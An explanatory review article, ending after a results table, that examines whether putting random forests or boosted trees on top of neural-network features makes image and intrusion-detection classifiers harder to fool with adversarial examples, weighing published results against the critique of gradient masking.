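# Are classifiers that put a tree ensemble on neural features harder to evade than neural networks alone?

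## What the hybrid classifier is and what evasion means

A hybrid classifier combines a neural network with a collection of decision trees. The network turns an input, usually an image, into a list of numbers called features, and the trees use those numbers to pick a class. Researchers have built such systems to sort medical scans, aerial photographs and malware, mostly hoping to improve accuracy. Some also claim that the hybrid is harder to evade than the neural network alone, meaning that an attacker has more difficulty forcing a wrong decision by making small, deliberate changes to an input. Most attacks on neural networks follow a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input moves the output fastest, and decision trees have no useful gradient. Critics reply that the same weaknesses remain and that the trees only make them harder to find. Others think the trees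 help only against attackers who know little about the model.

### From pixels to a class

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel. A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes them with filters, which are small grids of weights. In an example from *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), the filter covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in all three colours. At each position, the network multiplies each of the 75 numbers under the filter by its matching weight, then adds up the products and a constant. It repeats this across the whole image for each filter, so six filters produce six activation maps. Each map is a 28-by-28 grid of results, with high values where the patch resembles the filter's pattern.

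The network sets the negative values to zero and passes the maps to another layer of filters, which detect combinations of the earlier patterns. Pooling layers between them shrink the maps, for example by keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block. Filters in the first layer tend to respond to edges and colour contrasts, while deeper ones respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters. The last layers combine these features into one score per class. In the simplest case, each score is a weighted sum of the features, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. This final step is the decision layer, and everything before it is the feature extractor.

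The network learns its filters during training, which starts from arbitrary weights, measures how wrong the output is with a loss function, and repeatedly shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires derivatives of the loss through every layer, so designers build networks to have them. Stanford's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describes the whole network as a single differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores. An attacker can use the same derivatives to adjust the image while keeping the weights fixed.

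### How trees decide

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one number, such as whether feature 12 is above 0.8. The answers lead to a leaf, which holds a class or a set of class probabilities. For each question, the training algorithm chooses the feature and threshold that best separate the classes. A common measure is Gini impurity, 1 − Σpⱼ², where pⱼ is the share of class j in a group of examples. It is 0 for a group with only one class and 0.5 for an even mix of two.

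A single deep tree tends to memorise its training data, so practitioners combine many. In a random forest, each tree learns from its own random sample of the training examples, usually with a random subset of the features available at each split, and the trees' errors partly cancel. In Breiman's *Random Forests*, the trees vote for the most popular class. The version in scikit-learn, a free Python library, averages their class probabilities instead, as scikit-learn's *Ensembles* explains. Boosting grows shallow trees one after another, fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. XGBoost is a popular implementation. Forests and boosted trees are both tree ensembles, and like single trees, they make piecewise constant predictions, which are flat over whole regions of the input with sudden jumps in between. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* lists this property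 among the drawbacks of single trees.

A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose a feature extractor reduces each picture to two features, and for one particular picture they are z = (0.62, 0.30). Three trees, each with a single split, choose between "cat" and "dog". One tree votes "cat" if z₁ is above 0.5, another if z₁ is above 0.6, and another if z₂ is above 0.4. The picture gets two votes to one for "cat". The share of "cat" votes for every possible pair of features fits in a small table:

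| | z₁ up to 0.5 | z₁ above 0.5, up to 0.6 | z₁ above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **z₂ up to 0.4** | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **z₂ above 0.4** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The share is constant within a cell, so it stays at 2/3 if z₁ moves from 0.62 to 0.63, or to 0.90. A linear decision layer with the score 2z₁ + z₂, by contrast, gives this picture 1.54. Raising z₁ by 0.01 lifts that score to 1.56, so an attacker can tell from even a tiny change which way to move z₁.

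The effect of a pixel x on the score s is the effect of the features z on the score times the effect of the pixel on the features, or ∂s/∂x = ∂s/∂z · ∂z/∂x. With trees on top, ∂s/∂z is zero inside every cell and undefined at the edges. The dispute is over whether that zero gradient is a real obstacle to attackers or a case of gradient masking, in which inputs that fool the model lie close by but its gradients don't help attackers find them.

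### Building the hybrid

The construction takes four steps. Engineers train a neural network in the usual way, cut it at a chosen layer and discard what comes after, run the training images through the part they kept, and fit a tree ensemble to the resulting features and the correct labels. In Ding, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest*, security was the purpose. For AlexNet, a well-known image network, they kept the first five layers and put 300 trees on top. The hybrid's probability for class j is the plain average over its H trees,

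P(j | x) = (1/H) · Σₕ Pₕ(j | F(x)),

where F(x) is the list of features the extractor computes from image x and Pₕ is the probability that tree h assigns. No correction flows back from the trees to the network, so the extractor keeps the weights it learned with its original decision layer.

Most people build these systems for reasons other than resisting attackers. Panda (2016), in *Towards the effectiveness of Deep Convolutional Neural Network based Fast Random Forest*, wanted a fast and accurate classifier for data with many attributes and few examples. *Learning and Interpreting Gravitational-Wave Features from CNNs with a Random Forest Approach* (2025) uses a forest mainly because it ranks the features by their importance to the decision.

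The most systematic look at accuracy and training time comes from Barnišin and Popelínský (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Learning With Random Forest*. They fine-tuned GoogLeNet, a mid-sized image network, and paused after each pass through the data to fit forests of 100 trees, at most 20 splits deep, to the outputs of five different layers. The layers ranged from an early one with 150,528 outputs to the final one with just ten. The tests used small samples of clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST), handwritten letters (EMNIST) and photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100). The layer just before the final one, with 1,024 outputs, did well throughout:

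| Data and sample size | GoogLeNet accuracy | Forest on 1,024 features | GoogLeNet's time to peak | Hybrid's time to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 1,000 | 76.0% | 80.0% | 41 s | 19 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10,000 | 88.7% | 90.5% | 612 s | 309 s |
| EMNIST, 1,000 | 81.1% | 87.0% | 75 s | 50 s |
| EMNIST, 10,000 | 91.7% | 93.5% | 500 s | 209 s |
| CIFAR-100, 1,000 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 100 s | 145 s |
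| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 32.8% | 33.0% | 882 s | 2,635 s |

Barnišin and Popelínský summarize the hybrid's gain as a consistent 2% to 6%. That range fits their results on clothing and letters but overstates the gain on CIFAR-100. With 10,000 photographs, the hybrid gained 0.2 percentage points and took three times as long to match the network's accuracy. On the smallest clothing sample, a forest trained on raw pixels, without a neural network, already reached 79.8%, so the hybrid's lead over GoogLeNet there may be due more to the network's lack of data than to the combination. Barnišin and Popelínský did not attack either model, and higher accuracy on ordinary images is not evidence about accuracy on altered ones.

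Security applications show the same pattern. Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026), in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, turned malware files into images, overlaid heatmaps of the regions that drove a CNN's decision, and classified the results into 17 malware families. For greyscale images, the CNN alone scored 60.2%, and a forest on 256 of its features scored 66.8%. But a support vector machine, which has no trees, scored 65.8% on the same features. Most of the gain therefore came from replacing the CNN's decision layer, and using trees rather than a support vector machine added only one percentage point.

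### Evasion and how to measure it

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier gets it wrong. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Such attacks are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, traces early instances to 1988, cites work on spam filters from 2004, and dates the discovery of gradient-based attacks on neural networks to 2013. A later demonstration used black and white stickers on road signs. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong answer chosen by the attacker.

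Without a limit on the change, evasion would be trivial, since anyone can replace a cat picture with a dog picture. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget ε and require ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where x is the original, x′ is the altered version and the bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two versions, and ℓ0 counts how many numbers changed. Ding and colleagues give 0.031 as the usual ℓ∞ budget when pixel values span a range of one, which is about eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of a digital image. Changing all 3,072 numbers of a small picture by that much gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, so a budget can be interpreted only if the norm is known.

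Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack at a given budget. In the strict sense, an input counts only if no permitted change would fool the classifier. The accuracy measured under any one attack is therefore an upper limit, because a better attack might succeed where that one failed. Certified robustness, which requires a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the decision on a given input, can give a lower limit. In *Simple Post-Training Robustness Using Test Time Augmentations and Random Forest* (2021), measured accuracy varied widely with the attack. A random forest that works from the outputs of a neural network scored 93.8% on clean images, 91.2% under one attack, and 90.3% and 77.9% under two settings of another. None of these attacks was adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

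Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its aim. It can be converted to robust accuracy if the attack is untargeted and starts only from images that the classifier gets right. For example, a classifier with 90% clean accuracy and a 20% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 72% under that attack. Targeted rates can't be converted this way. In most of their tests, Ding and colleagues took each of the nine wrong classes in turn as the target and counted a success only when the classifier assigned the image to that class. If the attacker wanted a cat labelled "truck" and the classifier labelled it "dog", the attack counted as a failure even though the classifier was wrong. A low targeted rate can therefore make a defence look somewhat more robust than it is.

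### Four ways to find an adversarial example

Gradient attacks use the model's derivatives. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a small step in the direction that makes the wrong answer more likely, moves the image back within the budget if the step took it outside, and repeats. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error by minimising the size of the change together with a penalty that applies until the model predicts the wrong class.

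Score-query attacks need only the model's confidence scores. ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, changes the input slightly, queries the model again and estimates the slope from the difference in scores. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to a wrong prediction.

In a label-query attack, the attacker sees only the model's final class. Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model misclassifies and moves it towards the original while staying on the wrong side of the decision boundary. HopSkipJump does much the same with fewer queries. These attacks nearly always produce a misclassified image, so the useful measurement is how far that image is from the original.

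In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a surrogate model, often a neural network trained for the same task, and then tries them on the target model. This often works because different models tend to learn similar decision boundaries.

PGD needs gradients, so it cannot run directly on trees. For that reason, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which tests forests and XGBoost on phishing and network-traffic data, uses ZOO, Square Attack and HopSkipJump. "White-box" describes what attackers know, not the method they use, so PGD's inability to run on trees does not show that trees resist white-box attacks. A white-box attacker has the whole model, which for a hybrid includes every threshold in every tree, and can use those thresholds without computing a gradient. A black-box attacker has only the model's outputs, whether scores or labels.

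### Which attacker, and which network?

Whether hybrids are harder to evade depends first on the attacker. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tests a CNN that detects network intrusions. At a budget of 0.5, the detector caught 75.8% of malicious traffic when the attacks came from a surrogate model, 22.0% under white-box PGD, and 18.7% under SimBA, an attack that only queries scores. At a budget of 0.2, detection never fell below 90.9%. Any of these figures could be reported as the detector's robustness. Attackers outside the laboratory may use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing detector whose real adversaries cropped, masked or blurred images instead of optimising their attacks.

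The answer depends just as much on which network the hybrid is compared with. Ding and colleagues used ordinary, undefended networks, on which the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded every time. Almost any defence looks good next to that. A harder comparison is with an adversarially trained network, which is repeatedly trained on newly generated adversarial examples with their correct labels. Vassilev and colleagues count adversarial training among the most promising defences, though it reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Engineers can also build a hybrid on the features of such a network, and then any robustness might come entirely from the feature extractor, not the trees. Any claim that a hybrid resists evasion should therefore specify the attacker's knowledge and budget, and whether the hybrid was compared with an undefended network or an adversarially trained one.

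## The case that a tree layer stops evasion

The argument for putting trees on top of a network is that attackers need a gradient. White-box attackers compute it from the model's weights, and many black-box attackers estimate it from the model's scores. A random forest gives neither a usable gradient. The network underneath still supplies good features, which should keep accuracy on ordinary images close to what it was. If this is right, engineers can replace the last few layers of a vulnerable network with a forest and get a classifier that is almost as accurate and much harder to attack.

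Ding and colleagues argue that a forest differs from earlier defences because it has no gradient for attackers to recover. Those defences broke up the gradient, added randomness or made it vanish, but attackers could often get around them by approximating it. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the defended systems still being networks trained by backpropagation, the procedure that passes errors back through the layers to adjust the weights, which meant that a usable gradient still existed somewhere. They also argue that a forest's output is less useful to black-box attackers, who see only outputs, because it combines the results of many trees and is not a single continuous probability.

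Nobody disputes that forests lack useful gradients, and anyone can check the claim about accuracy by running the hybrid on ordinary images. The claim that strong attacks need the target's gradient is more open to doubt, because an attacker might use a gradient from a different network or search without one. Ding and colleagues tested both possibilities.

### Large drops in attack success

They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10 they built hybrids from AlexNet and from VGG-16, a deeper image network. For MNIST they used a seven-layer CNN. They cut each network near the layer where an attack's changes grew fastest, and fitted forests of 10 to 300 trees with up to 10,000 nodes per tree. In most tests they ran targeted attacks on 1,000 images that the original classifier got right.

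| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary images | Carlini-Wagner success | Success of examples made on the original network | ZOO success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 83.4% | 100% | – | 89.7% |
| AlexNet with forest | 82.7% | 0% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| VGG-16 | 93.5% | 100% | – | 86.8% |
| VGG-16 with forest | 90.6% | 0% | 9.7% | 3.6% |
| MNIST network | 99.2% | 100% | – | 98.9% |
| MNIST network with forest | 98.4% | 0% | 4.4% | 0.9% |

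The hybrids stayed accurate. The AlexNet and MNIST hybrids each lost less than one percentage point. The VGG-16 hybrid lost 2.9 points, which means about 45% more mistakes on ordinary images.

The drop in the Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate from 100% to 0% is the most striking result, but it is also the least informative, because the attack needs a gradient and the hybrid doesn't provide one. The result therefore doesn't show whether inputs that fool the hybrid lie close to the originals.

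Ding and colleagues' "ultra white-box" attack is a better test. The attacker has both the hybrid and the network it came from. They run Carlini-Wagner on the original network, where gradients are available, and then try the resulting images on the hybrid. The images fooled each of the three hybrids less than 10% of the time, even though each hybrid shares its early layers with the attacked network.

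Two choices in the set-up helped the defence. The attack used a confidence margin of zero, so it could produce images that only just crossed the original network's decision boundary. Such images can easily fail to fool a hybrid whose boundary is slightly different. The attacks were also targeted, so an error counted only if the hybrid chose the attacker's target class.

Larger forests were both more accurate and harder to fool with borrowed gradients. On AlexNet's features, 10 trees with 100 nodes each gave 74.2% accuracy and a 10.7% attack success rate, compared with 82.7% and 4.8% for 300 trees with 10,000 nodes. VGG-16 and the MNIST network showed the same overall trend. This favours the hybrid, because many defences give up accuracy to gain robustness. Ding and colleagues say they used smaller forests for VGG-16 and MNIST to save computation, but their main borrowed-gradient results match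 those of their largest forests. With the smaller forests they describe, the attack success rates were 11.1% for VGG-16 and 8.3% for MNIST.

Another version of the AlexNet hybrid kept more of the network and replaced only its last few layers. Adversarial examples made on the original network fooled this version 32.8% of the time. Retraining the network on adversarial examples before fitting the forest barely changed the success rate (33.5% with Carlini-Wagner examples and 33.9% with PGD), though the attacks needed larger changes to the inputs. Training the forest itself on Carlini-Wagner examples cut the rate to 16.2%. Both this version and the main AlexNet hybrid end in a forest and have no gradient, yet the same kind of attack succeeded only 4.8% of the time on the main hybrid, so something besides the missing gradient must account for the lower figure.

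ZOO provides the best evidence for the hybrid in these tests because it needs only scores and can run on any model. Ding and colleagues ran it for 15,000 iterations against the hybrids, compared with 1,500 against AlexNet and VGG-16, and it still almost always failed. (They took the figure for the plain MNIST network from the original ZOO paper.) The attack also changed the images much more, with the average distance from the original rising from 8.79 to 37.2 for AlexNet and from 2.0 to 185.2 for MNIST. These distances are hard to interpret, though, because the largest possible ℓ2 distance between two 784-pixel MNIST images is 28 if pixel values span a range of one.

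ZOO is particularly weak against trees because it compares the scores of two nearly identical inputs, and a forest usually gives both the same score. Other score-based attacks may therefore succeed where ZOO fails. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, XGBoost had a nearly perfect robustness index of 0.977 under ZOO, but it was highly susceptible to the kind of random search that Square Attack uses.

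### Where the advantage nearly disappears

Ding and colleagues ran two more black-box attacks, and the hybrid did little or no better than the plain network on either.

In the substitute attack, a type of transfer attack, the attacker sends images to the target, records its outputs and trains a surrogate network to reproduce them. For CIFAR-10, the attacker started with 1,500 images and expanded the set in five rounds, using VGG-16 to imitate AlexNet and AlexNet to imitate VGG-16. The attacker generated the adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the full budget in a single gradient step. Any misclassification counted as a success.

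| Target | Budget ε | Success on the plain network | Success on the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.03 | 19.2% | 19.8% |
| AlexNet | 0.1 | 47.2% | 44.9% |
| VGG-16 | 0.03 | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 70.3% | 69.7% |
| MNIST network | 0.4 | 45.7% | 43.1% |

The forest never lowered the attack success rate by more than 2.6 points, and for AlexNet at the smaller budget the hybrid did slightly worse than the network alone. Better imitation networks might also have produced stronger attacks, since the ones used on CIFAR-10 classified only 40% to 46% of images correctly. However, the highest success rates came from a budget about three times the usual one.

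The 9.7% success rate in the borrowed-gradient test is a poor estimate of what transfer attacks can do to this hybrid. That attacker had complete access to the original VGG-16, yet an attacker who could only send queries fooled the hybrid 69.7% of the time, and 12.5% of the time even at a budget of 0.03. Extra knowledge shouldn't make an attacker less successful, so the gap probably comes from the tests' different requirements. The borrowed-gradient test required a specific wrong class from the smallest change that worked on the original network, while the query test accepted any error after a larger change.

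The other test used Boundary Attack and measured robustness as the distance between the altered image and the original. Adding a forest raised the average distance from 4.58 to 5.87 for AlexNet and from 5.66 to 5.74 for VGG-16. On MNIST the distance fell from 16.6 to 11.1, so the attacker found adversarial examples closer to the originals for the hybrid than for the plain network.

This is weak evidence for either side because the runs were very short. Ding and colleagues attacked 100 images, aimed each at a single wrong class, and stopped after at most 100 steps. They tried five random directions at each step, while the attack's inventors used ten. Boundary Attack moves closer to the original image gradually, so a short run mostly measures its early progress. Longer runs could have widened, closed or reversed the gap between the hybrid and the network.

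Ding and colleagues also count attack time in the hybrid's favour. Boundary Attack took 0.86 seconds on the plain MNIST network and 5,499.6 seconds on the hybrid. But both runs had the same limit on steps, so much of the difference probably comes from how slowly their forest ran, and faster software would shrink it. Ding and colleagues conclude that the hybrid performs well against black-box attacks because it lowers the success rate, increases the distance or lengthens the attack. However, a longer attack is not enough to show robustness, since running any classifier on slower hardware would also lengthen the attack.

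They did not test attacks designed for trees. They cite one, published by Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph in 2016, but set it aside. They say that it handled regression trees, which output numbers, while they used classification trees, and that adversarial training could easily deal with it. They ran no experiment to check either point. Every attack they ran was either designed for neural networks or general enough to work on any model.

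### A separate forest as a check

A related proposal leaves the network intact and adds a random forest next to it. Alkhowaiter, Kholidy and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial-Aware Deep Learning System Based on a Secondary Classical Machine Learning Verification*, argue that the major attacks all exploit the structure of neural networks, so random forests should be "immune". The paper compares this to an army that checks its satellite messages against a radiotelegraph, which carries much less information but isn't affected when an enemy tampers with the satellite.

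The system's main network, a 34-layer model called ResNet-34, predicts a class for the image. The forest then ranks all the classes for the same image, without using the network's features. If the network's answer is among the forest's top k classes, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it flags the image as a likely attack. The value of k matters because the forest is a weak classifier. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ResNet-34's top class is correct for 77.47% of images, and the forest's top k classes include the correct one that often only when k is at least 22.

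Alkhowaiter and colleagues attacked ResNet-34 with FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary and steps just across it. They report success rates of 65.75% for FGSM and more than 98% for the others. The altered images also fooled two other neural networks about as often, while the forest's accuracy barely changed, and the claim of immunity rests on this contrast. They scored the detector with AUC, a measure of how well it separates attacked images from clean ones, where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect:

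| Detector | FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, k = 1 | 86.62 | 97.57 | 98.21 | 96.49 |
| Forest, k = 22 | 94.17 | 74.17 | 83.50 | 86.04 |
| Best of four earlier detectors | 93.65 | 84.20 | 94.58 | 83.09 |

The excellent scores for k = 1 are surprising for such a weak forest. With k = 1, the system flags every image on which the forest's first guess differs from the network's answer. A forest that needs 22 guesses to reach 77% accuracy must often be wrong on its first, so the system should raise many false alarms. The test was badly suited to measuring them because it counted an image as clean only if the network classified it correctly and the attack on it then failed. DeepFool succeeded 99.92% of the time, which left fewer than ten clean images out of 10,000. On a more accurate network attacked with FGSM, the AUC was 78.90 for k = 1 and 89.49 for k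 = 40.

None of these attacks targeted the forest. The assumed attacker knows that some detector is present but not what it is. Alkhowaiter and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have evaded forests in intrusion detection, and they leave attackers who know about this forest to future work. They found that images made to fool ResNet-34 didn't fool one weak forest, so "immune" is far too strong a word.

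Such images may also fool other kinds of model. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses examples computed on a CNN to attack a random forest, on the reasoning that models trained on similar data tend to divide up the inputs in similar ways. Alkhowaiter and colleagues also describe nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by its most similar training examples, as unaffected by the attacks. But in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026), examples transferred from neural networks substantially reduced the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines that used handcrafted image features, so a classifier isn't protected just because it isn't a neural network.

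Alkhowaiter and colleagues plan to improve their detector by giving the forest features from the network, which would make that part of the detector a hybrid in Ding and colleagues' sense. The forest would probably become more accurate, but it would lose the independence that the telegraph comparison depends on, because its features would come from the same layers that the attack distorts.

### The claim in 2025 and 2026

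Researchers still cite trees' lack of a gradient as a reason to use them, mostly in systems that combine several models. Their tests are usually narrower than those of Ding and colleagues.

Chahid, Chahid and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Statistical Invariants to Fortify CNN-Based Medical Diagnostics Against Adversarial Perturbations*, call random forests "inherently resistant to gradient-based attacks". Their system detects tampered X-rays by combining a CNN, weighted at 40%, with a forest of 200 trees, weighted at 60%. The forest uses handcrafted statistics such as the skew of the pixel values and high-frequency noise. They tested the system mainly with PGD, using an attacker who could see the CNN's gradients but didn't know about the rest of the system. The combination reached an AUC (where 1 is perfect) of 0.919 at a perturbation budget of 0.006, compared with 0.901 for the CNN alone.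 At 0.003, the scores were 0.863 and 0.842. These gains are modest, given that the attacker wasn't trying to fool the forest. Chahid and colleagues accept that an adaptive attack is possible and say only that it would require more computation.

In *SHIELD-IDS*, a paper on network intrusion detection, Zaman and Shahzad (2026) similarly argue that the gradients of boosted trees are zero almost everywhere, so the directions an attacker computes are largely uninformative. Their system screens out unusual inputs, smooths the rest, and takes a majority vote of six models, three of them tree ensembles. They ran FGSM only against the neural network and ZOO only against the random forest. On one dataset, accuracy under attack was 72.0% for the network, 79.5% for the forest and 84.5% for the full system.

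Despite the apparent improvement, the accuracy figures are little help in judging whether the trees made the system more robust, because always choosing the most common class would have beaten the full defence. In the same comparison, a support vector machine with no defence scored 86.5%. Its precision of 0.7482 and F1 score of 0.8024 are exactly what a classifier would get by giving every input the same label when 86.5% of inputs belong to that class.

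*Soft Learning* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical version of the claim. Its method averages many kinds of model, with weights chosen to fit the data. Trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers contribute no gradient, so the average resists gradient attacks when those models hold most of the weight. The result covers only white-box attacks that use gradients, not transfer or query attacks. If any neural network or linear model has some weight, the average still has a gradient that an attacker could use. The method's results on 37 datasets concern accuracy on ordinary data.

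The recent system closest to the original hybrid, described in *Image-Based Dual Defense Strategy for Adversarially Robust IDS in Smart Agriculture*, doesn't rely on its trees for protection. Saadouni, Gherbi and colleagues turn network traffic into images, extract features with VGG-16, select the most useful ones and classify them with a random forest. They treat this hybrid as vulnerable to FGSM, PGD and a related single-step attack, so they add adversarial training and a second network that tries to remove the attacker's changes before classification. With both defences, accuracy on attacked traffic was at least 99.39% at a budget of 0.1 and 96.50% at 0.3. The forest's accuracy under attack without these defences can't be determined from those figures.

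The most encouraging recent evidence for trees comes from detectors with no neural network. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, a random forest and XGBoost still caught more than 99% of malicious traffic under SimBA, the attack that got most of that traffic past the CNN. This held even when the attack ran for more than twice as long as in the main test. The study also used an exact search, which doesn't depend on gradients, to confirm that the trees were robust within the permitted changes. The result surprised the researchers, who couldn't explain it.

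This result is stronger than any of those for hybrids, but it doesn't transfer to them easily. The trees in that study worked directly on measurements of network traffic, and the attacker could alter only some of those measurements, by a limited amount. In a hybrid, the attacker changes the image, and the trees receive only the features that the neural network computes from it. A small change to the pixels can produce a change in the features large enough to cross many of the trees' thresholds at once.

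## The case that the tree layer only hides the gradient

Critics of the hybrid accept that a forest has no useful gradient but deny that this makes it robust. Robustness depends on whether adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget, and gradient masking only makes them harder to find. If the trees only mask the gradient, a different attack could succeed on the images where the Carlini-Wagner attack failed.

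In the earlier example with three trees, an attacker would estimate the same zero slope whether the picture was close to being misclassified or far from it. The picture had features z = (0.62, 0.30), and two of the three trees voted "cat". If the attacker estimates the slope by moving each feature up and down by 0.01, z₁ becomes 0.63 or 0.61, both above the threshold of 0.6, and z₂ becomes 0.31 or 0.29, both below 0.4. No tree changes its vote, so every estimated slope is zero. Yet lowering z₁ by 0.02 brings it to 0.60, no longer above the threshold, and the picture becomes a "dog" by two votes to one. If z₁ had started at 0.95, the estimated slope would also have been zero, but the attacker would have had to lower z₁ by 0.35.

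*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme case, in which an undefended network's final scores are rounded very finely. The gradient is then zero or undefined everywhere, so an ordinary gradient attack fails. But the network makes practically the same decisions, so it has practically the same adversarial examples. An attacker could find them by estimating slopes from slightly larger changes to the input, or by removing the rounding.

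Besides rounding, a forest draws new decision boundaries, which might lie further from the images than the old ones, or nearer. The comparison with rounding therefore shows that the hybrid's missing gradient is no evidence of strength, but it doesn't prove that the hybrid is weak.

### Kinds of masking and their symptoms

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can spoil the gradient by design. Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect because the defence includes a step with no derivative or with unstable arithmetic. Stochastic gradients occur when the defence adds randomness as the model runs, for example by resizing each image at random, so the gradient from any single run is unreliable. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when the defence passes the image through so many computations that the derivative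 shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

The definition of shattered gradients includes nonexistent ones, so Ding and colleagues' claim that their hybrid has no gradient to recover doesn't set it apart from defences that shatter gradients. One such defence, thermometer encoding, closely resembles a set of tree splits. It replaces each pixel value with the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. With ten levels, the questions are whether the value is above 0.1, above 0.2 and so on, so 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. This encoding has no gradient either. Its inventors designed an attack for such inputs and measured 50% accuracy under it on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced the hard thresholds with a sloping function when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%.

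The inventors had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack cut that to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The encoded network had trained on examples from a weak attack, so it hadn't learned to resist a strong one. Masking can therefore make a model easier to evade than it would be without the extra defence.

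In principle, a score that doesn't depend on any particular attack can also distinguish gradient masking from robustness. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) estimates how much an image can be altered before the classifier might change its answer. Reducing each colour from 8 bits to 3, which turns a smooth range of values into coarse steps, lowered the average estimate for the easiest wrong class from 0.142 to 0.102. However, the method ignores those steps when it computes gradients, so it could hardly have shown a benefit, and the result is more useful as an illustration of the distinction than as a test of it.

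Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking. Ding and colleagues' results show two of them:

| Warning sign | Results for the hybrid |
|---|---|
| Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks | Present: up to 69.7% success with a substitute network, against 0% for white-box Carlini-Wagner |
| Attacks with no limit on the change succeed less than 100% of the time | Present: 0% for Carlini-Wagner |
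| One-step attacks do better than iterative ones | No direct comparison |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | No test |
| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | Absent: with the substitute network, success rose from 12.5% to 69.7% |

The two attacks had different aims and budgets, so the 0% and 69.7% figures should be compared cautiously. But the Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, so an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a photograph of a truck. The VGG-16 hybrid would correctly label most truck photographs "truck", so a success rate of 0% is possible only if the attack isn't working.

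The substitute attack succeeded only 12.5% of the time at the usual budget, but it did hardly better against plain VGG-16, which the Carlini-Wagner attack fools every time. A low success rate under the substitute attack is therefore compatible with complete vulnerability. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks usually can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

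### ZOO and random search on the same trees

Ding and colleagues' best evidence was the failure of ZOO. They chose it as one of the strongest black-box attacks, but it had earned that reputation on neural networks. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, the attacker compares the objective f at two inputs that differ very slightly:

slope ≈ [f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)] / 2h,

where v selects a pixel and h is a small number. This takes two queries per pixel value. For Inception-v3, a large image network with 268,203 input values, a single full gradient would take 536,406 queries, so Chen and colleagues update only a few values at a time.

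The method's mathematical guarantees assume that f is smooth, but a forest's output isn't. In the three-tree example, steps of 0.01 gave a slope of zero. With h = 0.03, the attacker would compare z₁ = 0.65 with z₁ = 0.59, see the share of "cat" votes drop from 2/3 to 1/3, and know which way to move z₁. So the method fails because it tests only very small changes, and an attack that makes larger ones can avoid this failure. Square Attack does this, because its random changes are large and affect many values at once.

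In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mona Rajhans and Vishal Khawarey ran both attacks on the same random forests and XGBoost models. They used one dataset of phishing pages and three of network traffic, and allowed the attacker to change each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Their robustness index is the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to that maximum:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫₀^ε_max Acc(ε) dε.

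They approximated the integral from ten budgets, and they also ran HopSkipJump.

| Data | Model | Ordinary accuracy | RI, ZOO | RI, Square Attack | RI, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
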